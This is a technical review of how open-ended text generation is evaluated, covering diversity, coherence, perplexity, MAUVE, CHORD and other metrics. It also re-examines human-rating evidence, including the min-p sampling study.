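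Both scores average over tokens because every extra token lowers the total log-probability. Length still affects the average, because later tokens have more context behind them, which usually makes them easier to predict. This effect is extreme in a loop. In an invented example, a sentence's tokens have an average probability of 10% the first time, 60% when the sentence repeats and 95% on each later repeat. Once the sentence has appeared ten times, the coherence score is −0.32, compared with −2.30 for the sentence on its own, and the score keeps improving as the loop continues.

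### The 2022 WebText scores

Su and Collier calculated both kinds of score for GPT-2 Large's continuations of web documents. They used Meta's OPT models to measure coherence. The table gives the coherence scores from the largest of these, OPT-13B, and adds the average token probability that each score implies.

| Method | Diversity | Coherence | Average token probability | Average length in tokens |
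|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 5.38% | −0.60 | 55% | 147 |
| Beam search, width 4 | 4.04% | −0.46 | 63% | 138 |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.95 | 87.98% | −2.25 | 11% | 142 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 91.33% | −2.42 | 9% | 142 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 93.61% | −2.94 | 5% | 139 |
| Contrastive search, k = 5, α = 0.6 | 92.54% | −1.56 | 21% | 141 |

Greedy and beam search have the best coherence scores by a wide margin, but their diversity scores show that most of their text is repetition. Su and Collier attribute the high coherence to this repetition. Average text lengths are similar, so length explains little of the difference in coherence.

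They read the score for contrastive search differently. Because contrastive search scored well above the three sampling methods, they concluded that it best keeps a continuation consistent with its prefix. But contrastive search with k = 5 only picks from the five tokens to which GPT-2 gives the highest probability, while nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 sometimes picks an unlikely one. Another model trained on similar text will tend to give high probability to the same tokens as GPT-2, so contrastive search would score higher on this measure even if its text were no more consistent.

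Results from *Decoding Decoded* suggest that this accounts for most of the gap. Garces Arias and colleagues averaged coherence scores over seven models and three text collections. With five candidate tokens each, contrastive search with Su and Collier's settings and top-k sampling scored almost the same, at −1.62 and −1.66. With 50 candidate tokens, top-k sampling fell to −2.23 and contrastive search to −3.39.

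Su and Collier scored the text with three sizes of OPT in case one model was biased, and all three ranked the six methods in the same order. So the ranking isn't peculiar to one model size, but all three models still give high scores to predictable text.

The WebText table also has no row for human text, so it can't show what coherence score a good continuation should have. In *Decoding Decoded*, human text had a coherence score of −2.74, measured with OPT-2.7B. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 scored −2.21, closer to the human score than contrastive search's −1.62. Judged against the human score, many of the machine texts were too predictable, and those with higher coherence scores were further from human writing.

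In the same data, contrastive search with k = 50 and α = 1 failed in the opposite way. This setting ignores the model's probabilities among the 50 candidates and picks the token least similar to the earlier text. Its diversity score was 87.96%, not far below human text, but its coherence score was −5.76, and raters put it near the bottom.

### How to get a good perplexity without a model

In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) examined an extreme case of the weakness of likelihood scores. They studied diffusion language models, which start from noise or blanks and refine a whole passage over many steps. Calculating the exact probability such a model gives to a human text is impractical, so researchers usually use GPT-2 Large to score the model's own output.

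The problem follows from a short piece of algebra. Let G be the distribution of texts that a generator produces, R the scoring model's distribution and L the text length. Then

L × log(perplexity) = H(G) + D(G‖R)

H(G) is the entropy of the generator's output, which is higher when its texts are more varied. D(G‖R) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the generator's distribution is from the scoring model's. A generator can lower its perplexity by moving closer to the scoring model or by writing less varied texts, and perplexity alone doesn't show which happened.

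A generator gets the best possible perplexity by printing the scoring model's single most likely text every time. For example, suppose a coin comes up heads 60% of the time. A program that imitates the coin perfectly has a perplexity of 1.96, while one that prints only heads has a lower perplexity of 1.67, which counts as better.

Franca and Tong then built four generators that need no training and write nonsense. They compared them with trained models on texts of up to 1,024 tokens, using a public collection of web pages as the human text. Some of their results:

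| Source of the text | Perplexity | Token entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.050 |
| CoBit-M, a diffusion model | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.545 |
| Plaid, a diffusion model | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.051 |
| Ordinary left-to-right model | 35.3 | 5.58 | 0.047 |
| MDLM, a diffusion model | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.044 |
| The 400 commonest tokens in order, over and over | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.000 |
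| Random common tokens, with the second half copying the first | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.053 |
| Random common five-token phrases | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.276 |
| Random draws from the 64 commonest tokens | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.144 |

A fixed list of common tokens, starting with a comma and "the", beat almost every trained model. The text goes through the list two and a half times, and GPT-2 can probably predict the later repetitions from the first. With some shorter lists, perplexity fell to between 4.7 and 7.1, far below that of human text.

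Researchers often report token entropy alongside perplexity as a safeguard. Entropy is high when a text uses many different tokens about equally often, so a text that repeats one word scores low. But the list of 400 tokens had the highest entropy of all. Self-BLEU detects the list, because every output is identical, but misses the generator that copies its own first half. The diversity score would be low for both, at about 6% for the list and at most 13% for the copying generator. It would miss a generator that prints the same well-written page every time, which can be detected only by comparing texts with each other.

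These failures also affect trained models. Of the twelve trained models, CoBit-M had the lowest perplexity but ranked last on average across six measures of closeness to human text. As Franca and Tong increased the number of refinement steps, its perplexity improved but its texts became more alike.

They left the trivial generators out of their human comparison because the output is obvious nonsense. Nine raters compared 35-word excerpts from the twelve trained models and from human text, and the analysis used 300 of their judgements. Human text came third, behind two diffusion models. Its Elo rating was 73 points below the top model's, so raters would be expected to prefer the top model's text about 60% of the time. With around 46 comparisons per source, a gap of that size could easily be chance. Excerpts of 35 words are also too short to show whether a whole text is coherent.

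Perplexity still has some value. Across the twelve trained models, the ranking by perplexity had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking by one judge model, a language model that compares texts in place of people. When Franca and Tong added the trivial generators, the correlation fell to 0.46.

### Do the scores follow human ratings?

Garcés Arias compared diversity and coherence scores with the LMU ratings of 250 machine texts. He calculated both scores after every token, which gave each text two curves. He then used dynamic time warping to measure how close each curve came to those of the 50 human texts. This method stretches two curves until they line up as closely as possible, then adds up the remaining differences.

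Closeness to the human diversity curves had a rank correlation of 0.536 with the ratings (95% interval 0.442 to 0.615), compared with 0.146 (0.012 to 0.285) for closeness to the human coherence curves. The coherence score itself, computed over the whole text, correlated negatively with the ratings of both raters (−0.226 and −0.053), so if anything they preferred the less predictable texts.

The curves may not be worth the extra work. A text's final diversity score, which needs no human reference, had a correlation of 0.511, which is 0.025 lower than the curves' correlation. The interval for this difference runs from −0.082 to 0.141, so Garcés Arias couldn't tell which measure is better. The interval also doesn't show that the two are equivalent. With a margin of 0.05, the whole interval would have to lie between −0.05 and 0.05, but it is more than twice as wide as that range and wouldn't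 fit even if the observed difference were zero.

Because the LMU texts vary so much in length, Garcés Arias repeated the analysis on only the first 64 or 128 tokens, leaving out prompts for which any text was shorter. The diversity score's correlation with the raters' scores was 0.388 at 64 tokens and 0.547 at 128. After he adjusted for the decoding method, the correlations were 0.342 and 0.501, so the result doesn't come only from raters disliking beam search. But on the full texts, the correlation differed a lot between the two raters, at 0.560 for one and 0.276 for the other.

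*Decoding Decoded* had found almost no correlation between diversity and human judgements, probably because of the texts it used. It included extreme settings of contrastive search, which produce varied gibberish, while the LMU texts came from one moderate setting per method, where repetition was a more common fault. A diversity score helps find repetitive texts, so its correlation with ratings depends on how many of the bad texts are repetitive.

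### Combining the scores

Since repetition lowers diversity and gibberish lowers likelihood, an obvious remedy is to require both to be good. Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation*, proposed Q*Text, which combines diversity, coherence and perplexity:

Q*Text = Σ w × M × exp(−α(M − μ)²) / Σ w

M is one of the three scores, rescaled so that the worst text in the collection gets 0 and the best gets 1, and w is its weight. The exponential factor shrinks a score's contribution as the score moves away from a target μ, and α sets how quickly. The formula can therefore give a text a lower result for being too predictable, which a plain average can't do.

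The researchers chose nine numbers (the weights, targets and penalties) to maximize the formula's correlation with human ratings. Diversity received a weight of 3.853, coherence 0.834 and perplexity 0.586, so diversity has 73% of the total weight. The correlation was 0.55 on the same ratings they had used for tuning. Garcés Arias later used the formula with equal weights and no tuning, and got 0.612 on the 250 LMU texts. The two figures come from different evaluations, but neither is evidence that the tuned weights work on other texts.

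Any set of weights assumes how much extra repetition a reader would accept for a given gain in predictability. Rescaling makes that amount depend on which texts are in the comparison. In *Decoding Decoded*, average coherence scores ran from −5.76 to −0.55, and the gap of 0.59 between contrastive search (k = 5, α = 0.6) and nucleus sampling (p = 0.95) covered 11% of that range. If the researchers had left out every setting that scored below −3.07, the same gap would have covered 23%, and coherence would have counted about twice as much with the same weight.

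Even the sign of a score's correlation with the ratings can be wrong. One of Garcés Arias's measures compared the average height of a machine text's curves with that of the matching human text's curves, and its correlation with the ratings was 0.527. Another compared how much the curves varied, and its correlation was −0.525. Averaging all the components gave a correlation of −0.106, because components with opposite signs cancelled out.

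One Q*Text result looks like a mistake, possibly in the labels or the scores. Contrastive search with k = 1 got the top score for 72% of the 5,261 prompts. With only one candidate token, contrastive search is greedy search whatever the value of α, and in *Decoding Decoded* those settings had diversity scores of about 10%. A formula that gives diversity most of the weight shouldn't rank them first. The paper also reports different coherence scores for two k = 1 settings with the same model and prompt, which should have produced identical text.

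A partial ordering compares methods without weighting the scores. For each prompt, Garces Arias and colleagues ranked one method above another only if at least one of the three scores favoured it and none favoured the other. Among 354 combinations of model and decoding setting, very few pairs had a consistent winner, because higher coherence usually came with lower diversity.

They also looked for the most typical ordering of four leading methods and found that it was the empty ordering, in which none of the four ranks above another. This is less informative than it sounds because of how the technique measures typicality. It takes sets of observed orderings and counts how often a given ordering includes every ranking the whole set shares and no ranking that is absent from the whole set. Most sets share no rankings, so the empty ordering nearly always meets both conditions. Only one of the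 1,314 prompts produced the empty ordering, while another ordering appeared for 646 prompts and came out as the least typical.

Partial orderings also assume that higher coherence and lower perplexity are better. Text that loops scores well on both, so it doesn't rank below a good text, no matter how repetitive it is.

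## What do embedding-based metrics measure, and do they agree with raters?

Word-overlap scores such as BLEU penalize a good continuation for using different words from the human text. Embedding-based metrics depend less on the exact wording. Some compare a machine text with one human reference, while others, called distribution metrics, compare a collection of machine texts with a collection of human texts.

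### Matching tokens by meaning

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, introduced a metric that compares a text with its reference token by token. A language model, usually BERT or a relative of it, gives each token an embedding that depends on the surrounding sentence, so "bank" gets different numbers next to "river" than next to "loan". BERTScore then finds the most similar token in the other text, using cosine similarity. Recall is the average of these best similarities over the tokens of the reference, and precision is the average over the tokens of the machine text. The final score combines them:

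F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the reference "people like foreign cars", Zhang and colleagues note that BLEU wrongly scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". Suppose, using invented numbers, that the four reference words have best similarities of 0.70, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95 with words in the sentence about imported cars. Recall is the average of these, 0.825. If the same words pair up in the other direction, precision and F1 are also 0.825, although the two sentences share only the word "cars".

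Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the output of 363 translation and image captioning systems, and it generally agreed with human judgements better than earlier metrics did. Those results may not carry over to open-ended generation, where comparing a text with a single reference is still a problem. The whale continuation describes a different event from the human text, so many of its words have no close match there, and more accurate embeddings wouldn't change that because "whale" and "reef" mean different things.

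### How MAUVE compares two collections

MAUVE, from Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, doesn't pair texts at all. It measures two kinds of error together: the machine may write texts that people wouldn't write, and it may fail to write some of the texts that people do. The calculation has seven steps:

1. Collect human texts and machine texts. The main tests used 5,000 of each, up to 1,024 tokens long including the prefix.
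2. Run every text through GPT-2 Large and keep the embedding at the last token, which stands for the whole text.
3. Put all the embeddings together and sort them into clusters of nearby points. The default is 500 clusters.
4. Calculate what share of the human texts falls in each cluster, and do the same for the machine texts. This gives two histograms, P for human and Q for machine.
5. Mix the histograms: R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with λ between 0 and 1.
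6. Calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergences D(Q‖R) and D(P‖R), and turn each one into a number between 0 and 1 with exp(−5 × D).
7. Repeat for many values of λ, plot the pairs of numbers as a curve, and take the area under it.

The area is 1 if the histograms are identical and close to 0 if they hardly overlap. The mixture R is necessary because D(P‖Q) is infinite whenever a cluster contains human texts but no machine texts. R avoids this because it has a share above zero wherever either histogram does.

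Suppose a collection of sea stories has only three clusters (the numbers are invented):

| Cluster | Human, P | Machine, Q | Even mixture, R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storms | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Trade | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Whales | 20% | 0% | 10% |

For the even mixture, the divergences are

D(P‖R) = 0.4 × log(0.4/0.5) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.4) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.1) = 0.049

D(Q‖R) = 0.6 × log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.4) = 0.109

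Step 6 turns these into 0.78 and 0.58. Other mixtures give the rest of the curve:

| Share of P in the mixture | Horizontal: exp(−5 × D(Q‖R)) | Vertical: exp(−5 × D(P‖R)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 25% | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 75% | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 1.00 |

From the last point the curve runs straight across to the vertical axis. The area under it, and so the MAUVE score, is 0.73.

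Swapping the two histograms swaps the axes, which leaves the area unchanged. So MAUVE would also be 0.73 if people never wrote about whales and 20% of the machine's stories did. A rater would notice the unwanted whale stories in this case, but wouldn't notice that whale stories were missing in the original one.

### What affects a MAUVE score

MAUVE counts all texts in a cluster the same, so its score depends on what the clusters separate. Pillutla and colleagues examined clusters of news articles and found that seven of the 21 clusters with at least 20 texts contained articles from only one or two websites. One cluster consisted of articles from Canadian newspapers and one Baltimore paper, and another of articles from three investment sites. MAUVE's measure of closeness to human text therefore includes subject and source as well as quality.

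The MAUVE score also depends on the settings. Every decoding method scored close to 1 with fewer than 100 clusters and close to 0 with more than 2,000. Smaller samples gave higher and less stable scores. In *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2022) later added 0.5 to each cluster's text count so that no count was zero, which raised the score of GPT-2 XL with nucleus sampling from 0.940 to 0.955. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the settings match.

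Under fixed settings, MAUVE avoids some of the errors that come from using perplexity. In the 2021 tests with GPT-2 XL, the MAUVE score was 0.016 for greedy search, 0.882 for pure sampling and 0.940 for nucleus sampling. Pillutla and colleagues also built a generator to get a human-like perplexity from bad text. It started each text with random tokens for the first 15%, then chose each later token to bring the perplexity as close as possible to that of human text. The output was gibberish with a perplexity of 12.55, compared with 12.60 for human text, but its MAUVE score was 0.057.

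### Fréchet distance and MMD

Two other distances also compare collections of embeddings, without sorting them into clusters. Fréchet distance, which researchers use widely for images, treats each collection as a bell-shaped cloud and compares the clouds' centres and spreads. If each embedding were a single number, the squared distance would be

(difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

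The full Fréchet distance also compares how the numbers in an embedding vary together. It can't detect differences that leave the means, standard deviations and correlations unchanged. For example, if each embedding is a single number, and half of the machine texts lie at −1 and half at +1, their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. If the human texts form a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, the Fréchet distance is zero even though the two distributions differ.

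Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) makes no assumption about shape. It compares the similarity of texts within each collection with their similarity across collections:

MMD² = average similarity between machine texts + average similarity between human texts − 2 × average similarity between a machine text and a human text

The usual similarity for two embeddings a and b is exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how close two texts must be to count as similar. If machine and human texts mix evenly, the average similarity is about the same among machine texts, among human texts, and between the two groups, so MMD² is near zero.

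### Raters contradict MAUVE

*An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022) compared two decoding methods and found that MAUVE scores disagreed with raters' judgments. Su had helped to invent one of the methods, contrastive search. Both methods used GPT-2 XL to continue 32-token prefixes from news, Wikipedia and fiction, up to a length of 256 tokens. For contrastive decoding, Su and Xu used texts that Li and colleagues had published. For contrastive search, they generated new texts because they couldn't reproduce the scores that Li and colleagues had reported for it.

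Four native speakers from a grading platform compared the two methods' texts in pairs, in random order, for 150 randomly chosen prefixes. They judged which text was more likely to be written by a human, considering coherence, fluency and informativeness. MAUVE scores here are out of 100.

| Texts | MAUVE, contrastive decoding | MAUVE, contrastive search | Raters chose contrastive decoding | No preference | Raters chose contrastive search |
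|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 92.20 | 84.14 | 29.5% | 2.0% | 68.5% |
| Wikipedia | 91.46 | 77.97 | 33.0% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Fiction | 93.17 | 84.74 | 32.0% | 1.0% | 67.0% |

Raters preferred contrastive search about two to one in every domain, but contrastive decoding had much higher MAUVE scores. The raters' preference is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of prefixes. All the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests 200 verdicts per domain, with four raters each judging 50 prefixes. Even if the four raters had always agreed, leaving only 50 independent results per domain, a preference of this size would be just about significant. However, the results still reflect only four people's judgement.

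Su and Xu concluded that MAUVE "does not accurately reflect human preferences". When they varied the number of candidate tokens in contrastive search from 2 to 10 on the Wikipedia texts, contrastive search still had a lower MAUVE score than every other method except greedy search. They recommended metrics that consider both diversity and coherence, because contrastive search beat contrastive decoding on both in all three domains. This result is weak support for the coherence score, which tends to favour any method that picks only from the few likeliest tokens.

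MAUVE may still have worked as intended despite these results. A method can write texts that each read well but are more alike, or more predictable, than a collection of human texts. Raters judging one text at a time would then prefer that method's texts, while MAUVE would correctly score the collection as further from human writing. Likewise, 60 heads in 100 tosses is a normal result for the biased coin, but a program that produced exactly 60 heads every time would imitate the coin poorly.

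The wording of Su and Xu's question slightly weakens this explanation. Their raters judged which text a human had more likely written, so they were judging human-likeness too, although the three criteria pushed them towards quality. But they still compared two texts at a time rather than whole collections.

Another possible explanation is text length. Su and Xu calculated MAUVE on only the first 128 tokens of each text, following Li and colleagues, while raters apparently read the whole text. In the examples Su and Xu print, one contrastive decoding text starts repeating the word "company" at length, and another starts repeating "I. I. I. I." If such breakdowns usually come late, raters saw many that were left out of the MAUVE calculation. Calculating MAUVE on exactly what the raters read would test this.

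MAUVE scores sometimes match raters' preferences between decoding methods. In Li and colleagues' own evaluation, raters preferred contrastive decoding to nucleus sampling on Wikipedia texts by 71.4% to 20.2%, and contrastive decoding also had the higher MAUVE score, 91.46 against 86.54.

### Nine ways to damage a text

Another way to test a metric is to damage good texts and see whether the score changes. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* with 500 passages from web pages, Wikipedia and Reddit. A language model made four kinds of edit, each to up to three sentences of a passage. It contradicted an earlier statement, reversed a cause and effect, broke the link between sentences or changed the subject. In one passage it added "but the moon is made of green cheese" to a sentence about a suicide. Simple programs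 made five other kinds of change by reordering sentences, shuffling words, repeating sentences, or replacing sentences with ones from a diffusion language model or from unrelated documents.

As a control, the language model also paraphrased up to three sentences without changing their meaning. A metric that responds to every change can look sensitive without being useful, so Liu and colleagues counted damage as detected only if the metric reliably responded more strongly to it than to the paraphrases.

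They also proposed a metric, CHORD, which places each text in a prompt that ends "considering its coherence and ordering of its ideas, means in one word:" and runs it through Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. CHORD uses the model's internal numbers at the end of the prompt as the embedding, without having the model write the word, and compares the collections with MMD.

The table shows how strongly each metric responded to the most severe version of each change. The unit is the metric's standard deviation when it compares two samples of human text, and bold marks detected damage. For MAUVE, Liu and colleagues used a related summary of the same histograms, because the usual score stays near zero once differences are large.

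| Change | Perplexity | MAUVE, GPT-2 embeddings | MAUVE, ELECTRA embeddings | Fréchet, BERT embeddings | MMD, MiniLM embeddings | CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed cause | 0.8 | 23.1 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | **25.6** |
| Contradiction | 1.1 | 27.6 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | **84.3** |
| Broken transition | 0.5 | 21.0 | 3.7 | 0.8 | **33.3** | **331** |
| Change of subject | 1.8 | 18.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 | **4.9** | **79.7** |
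| Reordered sentences | **7.4** | 24.5 | **13.7** | 1.0 | −0.3 | **358** |
| Shuffled words | **46.9** | 1.1 | **72.5** | **9.7** | 0.4 | **740** |
| Repeated sentences | **62.4** | **56.5** | **89.7** | **60.7** | **18.9** | **857** |
| Sentences from a diffusion model | **62.4** | **35.8** | **81.2** | **24.5** | **69.5** | **1150** |
| Sentences from other documents | **35.9** | **44.9** | **76.2** | **12.5** | **62.5** | **1082** |
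| Harmless paraphrase | 1.4 | 27.3 | 2.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 6.0 |

MAUVE with its usual GPT-2 embeddings did worst, detecting three of the nine kinds of damage. Harmless paraphrases changed its score a lot, while shuffled words hardly changed it. With embeddings from ELECTRA, another language model, it detected five kinds, including shuffled words, and paraphrases changed its score little. Only CHORD detected contradictions and reversed causes.

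Liu and colleagues combined four kinds of embedding with four distances to test which part of a metric matters most. GPT-2 embeddings with CHORD's distance detected only three of the nine kinds of damage, while CHORD's embeddings with MAUVE's clusters detected all nine. The embedding matters more than the distance because no distance can detect a difference that the embedding doesn't capture. The distance mainly affected how many texts a metric needed, and MMD needed fewer than the others to detect contradictions. Pillutla and colleagues had already called the embedding the key component in their 2022 paper.

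Last-token embeddings give too much weight to the end of a text. Liu and colleagues added one off-topic sentence and used a smaller Qwen model without a prompt. The response was 16 times as strong when the sentence came at the end as when it came at the start. With the coherence prompt, the ratio fell to 1.7. But the prompt helps only if the model can follow it. CHORD detected 38 of 40 combinations of damage and severity with Qwen3.5-27B, but only 2 with GPT-2 XL.

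CHORD's perfect result needs some caution because the researchers designed the metric and the test around the same property. The model that edited the passages also came from the Qwen family, so CHORD might have recognized its style. Liu and colleagues checked this by repeating the edits with a Mistral model, and CHORD still detected 11 of 12 combinations of edit and severity, compared with 10 before. Nor does CHORD measure only coherence. In a separate test, the version with the coherence prompt detected when 5% of a collection of safe chatbot answers had been swapped for unsafe ones. A high CHORD score shows that a collection differs from human text but not in what way. (When Liu and colleagues had the same Qwen model rate each passage's coherence directly, its ratings also detected all nine kinds of damage.)

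They also tested the metrics on three decoding settings, with GPT-2 Medium continuing web pages for 128 tokens. By CHORD, nucleus sampling was closest to human text (58), followed by sampling at a temperature of 1.6 (145) and greedy search (217). Under MAUVE, the high-temperature text scored 0.94, higher than both human continuations (0.92) and nucleus sampling (0.80). But each comparison used only 80 texts per side, so at Liu and colleagues' usual rate of one cluster per ten texts, MAUVE would have had just eight clusters.

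### What can eight systems prove?

The main evidence that MAUVE agrees with raters comes from a 2021 study by Pillutla and colleagues. They used four sizes of GPT-2, each with pure sampling and with nucleus sampling, for eight systems. Adding the human continuations gave nine sources of text and 36 possible pairs. Mechanical Turk workers compared each pair on 90 prefixes, 3,240 comparisons in all, and judged which text was more interesting, which made more sense and which was more likely to have been written by a human.

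Pillutla and colleagues turned the verdicts into scores with a Bradley–Terry model. The table gives the scores for human-likeness next to MAUVE.

| GPT-2 size and method | Raters' score | MAUVE | Rank by raters | Rank by MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XL, nucleus | 15.7 | 0.940 | 1 | 1 |
| Large, nucleus | 12.6 | 0.936 | 2 | 2 |
| XL, pure sampling | 9.0 | 0.882 | 3 | 4 |
| Medium, nucleus | −3.4 | 0.915 | 4 | 3 |
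| Large, pure sampling | −6.9 | 0.845 | 5 | 6 |
| Small, nucleus | −15.8 | 0.878 | 6 | 5 |
| Small, pure sampling | −27.5 | 0.589 | 7 | 7 |
| Medium, pure sampling | −30.8 | 0.373 | 8 | 8 |

The Spearman correlation measures how similar two rankings are. For n systems it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a system's two ranks. Four systems are off by one place here, so ρ = 1 − 24/504 = 0.952. Perplexity had a correlation of 0.810.

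The 0.952 correlation depends partly on which random samples were drawn, because several MAUVE scores are so close that a new set could reverse their order. In the 2022 paper, Pillutla and colleagues recalculated the correlation with every score allowed to move by one standard deviation in the least favourable direction, and it fell to 0.857.

Liu and colleagues then reanalysed the same 3,240 judgements and got a very different result for MAUVE:

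| Analysis | Metric | Human-like | Makes sense | Interesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | MAUVE, GPT-2 embeddings | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 2021 | Perplexity | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 2026 | MAUVE, GPT-2 embeddings | −0.21 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| 2026 | MAUVE, ELECTRA embeddings | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| 2026 | Fréchet, BERT embeddings | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 2026 | MMD, MiniLM embeddings | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
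| 2026 | Perplexity | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 2026 | CHORD | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

Both analyses use the same raters' verdicts but calculate MAUVE from different texts. In 2021, Pillutla and colleagues used 5,000 texts per system, each up to 1,024 tokens long, although the raters saw at most 256 tokens. Liu and colleagues used the texts the raters had read, about 600 per system, cut to 256 tokens. They also took their human texts from a different collection of web pages.

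On these shorter texts, MAUVE with GPT-2 embeddings gave all eight systems similar scores, so small variations could change their ranking. Length also affects MAUVE in other tests. When Liu and colleagues compared seven sources of web text, GPT-2 Large ranked last on MAUVE with texts of up to 384 tokens and fifth with texts of up to 512. The last-token embedding may be part of the problem, since cutting every text at 256 tokens often puts the last token in the middle of a sentence. The ELECTRA version, which averages over all tokens, didn't have this problem.

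The 2021 correlation shows that MAUVE can rank these systems much as raters do when it is computed on thousands of long texts. Many studies of decoding methods have a few hundred short texts, and the correlation doesn't show that MAUVE works on samples like these.

With only eight systems, even a high correlation is imprecise. If the eight were a random sample of systems, a rough 95% interval would be 0.75 to 0.99 for a correlation of 0.95, and 0.25 to 0.96 for a correlation of 0.81. MAUVE's drop to −0.21 is too large to dismiss as this kind of noise, but the differences among the other metrics could be noise. Swapping two neighbouring systems in the ranking changes the correlation by 0.024, so CHORD's 0.98 and the Fréchet distance's 0.95 are about one swap apart.

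The raters' ranking is also uncertain, so a metric that matched it perfectly would be matching some noise. With 90 verdicts per pair, the difference between two Bradley–Terry scores has a standard error of about 10 points, even if all the verdicts are independent. Five of the seven gaps between neighbouring systems are smaller than that. The Bradley–Terry model also predicts that raters would choose human text over the best GPT-2 system only 58% of the time, so these crowd workers didn't distinguish very clearly between the sources.

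A simple ranking that ignores the generated text also correlates highly with the raters' ranking of these eight systems. Sorting them by model size, with nucleus sampling ahead of pure sampling at each size, gives a correlation of 0.88. Perplexity's correlation was the same in the 2026 analysis and lower in the 2021 one.

Someone choosing a decoding method usually has one model and wants to know which method to use with it. This study compared only two methods, and nucleus sampling beat pure sampling at every model size, so a metric only has to rank nucleus sampling above pure sampling to get the choice right. The study didn't include contrastive search or contrastive decoding, so CHORD's 0.98 doesn't show which of those two it would rank higher.

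## How well do claims that one decoding method is better hold up?

Papers that introduce a decoding method usually report that it beats the older ones. Holtzman and colleagues called nucleus sampling the best available method for long texts. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2021) found no consensus on which method was best, or even on how to compare them. Since then, the inventors of min-p sampling have reported that it beats nucleus sampling in their tests, and *Top-H Decoding* (2025) reports a method that beats min-p.

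The min-p claim is worth examining closely because its inventors published their raters' scores and other researchers reanalysed them. Nguyen and colleagues presented min-p in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, as an oral, a format given to about 1% of submissions. The paper's final abstract says that human evaluations show "a clear preference for min-p sampling" in both quality and creativity.

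### The first human study

Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B the prompt "Write me a creative story?" at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. At each temperature they used a low-diversity setting (a fraction of 0.2 for min-p, p = 0.1 for nucleus sampling) and a high-diversity setting (0.05 for min-p, 0.9 for nucleus sampling). Raters read three short samples for each method and condition. They scored quality from 1 to 10, and also diversity, meaning how different the three stories felt. Of 70 people, 54 passed the attention checks.

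| Setting | Temperature | Quality, min-p | Quality, nucleus | Diversity, min-p | Diversity, nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 7.06 | 5.96 | 5.83 | 2.40 |
| Low | 2 | 7.62 | 5.43 | 6.91 | 1.83 |
| Low | 3 | 7.74 | 5.75 | 7.60 | 2.25 |
| High | 1 | 8.02 | 7.67 | 7.74 | 7.04 |
| High | 2 | 7.98 | 7.75 | 7.96 | 7.66 |
| High | 3 | 7.57 | 7.11 | 7.66 | 7.49 |

Min-p has the higher average every time, and Nguyen and colleagues wrote that it "consistently scored higher" across all settings. They supported this with a single paired t-test that pooled all the conditions and both kinds of score. A paired t-test checks whether the average difference between each rater's two scores is larger than chance would explain.

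A pooled test can only show that min-p did better on average, and most of that advantage comes from one poor choice of setting for nucleus sampling, p = 0.1. About 90% of the total gap in the table is in the low-diversity rows, which use this setting. With p = 0.1, nucleus sampling keeps only the most likely token whenever that token has a probability of at least 10%, so it is almost greedy search. The three stories would be nearly the same, which probably explains the diversity scores of about 2. The first author later called the low-diversity settings "quite experimental" and advised critics to look at the high-diversity ones.

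### The missing third of the scores

The raters had also scored plain sampling, which uses a temperature but no cut-off. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, found these scores in the published data. The scores for plain sampling made up a third of the total, but the version of the min-p paper that the conference reviewers read didn't mention them. The omission matters because people would use plain sampling if they adopted no new method. With only nucleus sampling for comparison, a reader can't tell whether min-p does well or nucleus sampling does badly.

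Schaeffer and colleagues then tested each high-diversity comparison separately. Two kinds of score, three temperatures and two rivals make 12 tests, with these p-values:

| Min-p compared with | Score | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Quality | 0.370 | 0.260 | 0.001 |
| Nucleus sampling | Quality | 0.023 | 0.121 | 0.025 |
| Plain sampling | Diversity | 0.378 | 0.034 | 0.201 |
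| Nucleus sampling | Diversity | 0.006 | 0.078 | 0.195 |

Five of the 12 p-values are below 0.05. But when there is no real difference, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, so 12 independent tests have a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of producing at least one. The Bonferroni correction keeps that chance at 5% or less by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold drops to 0.05 / 12 = 0.0042, and only the quality comparison with plain sampling at temperature 3 passes.

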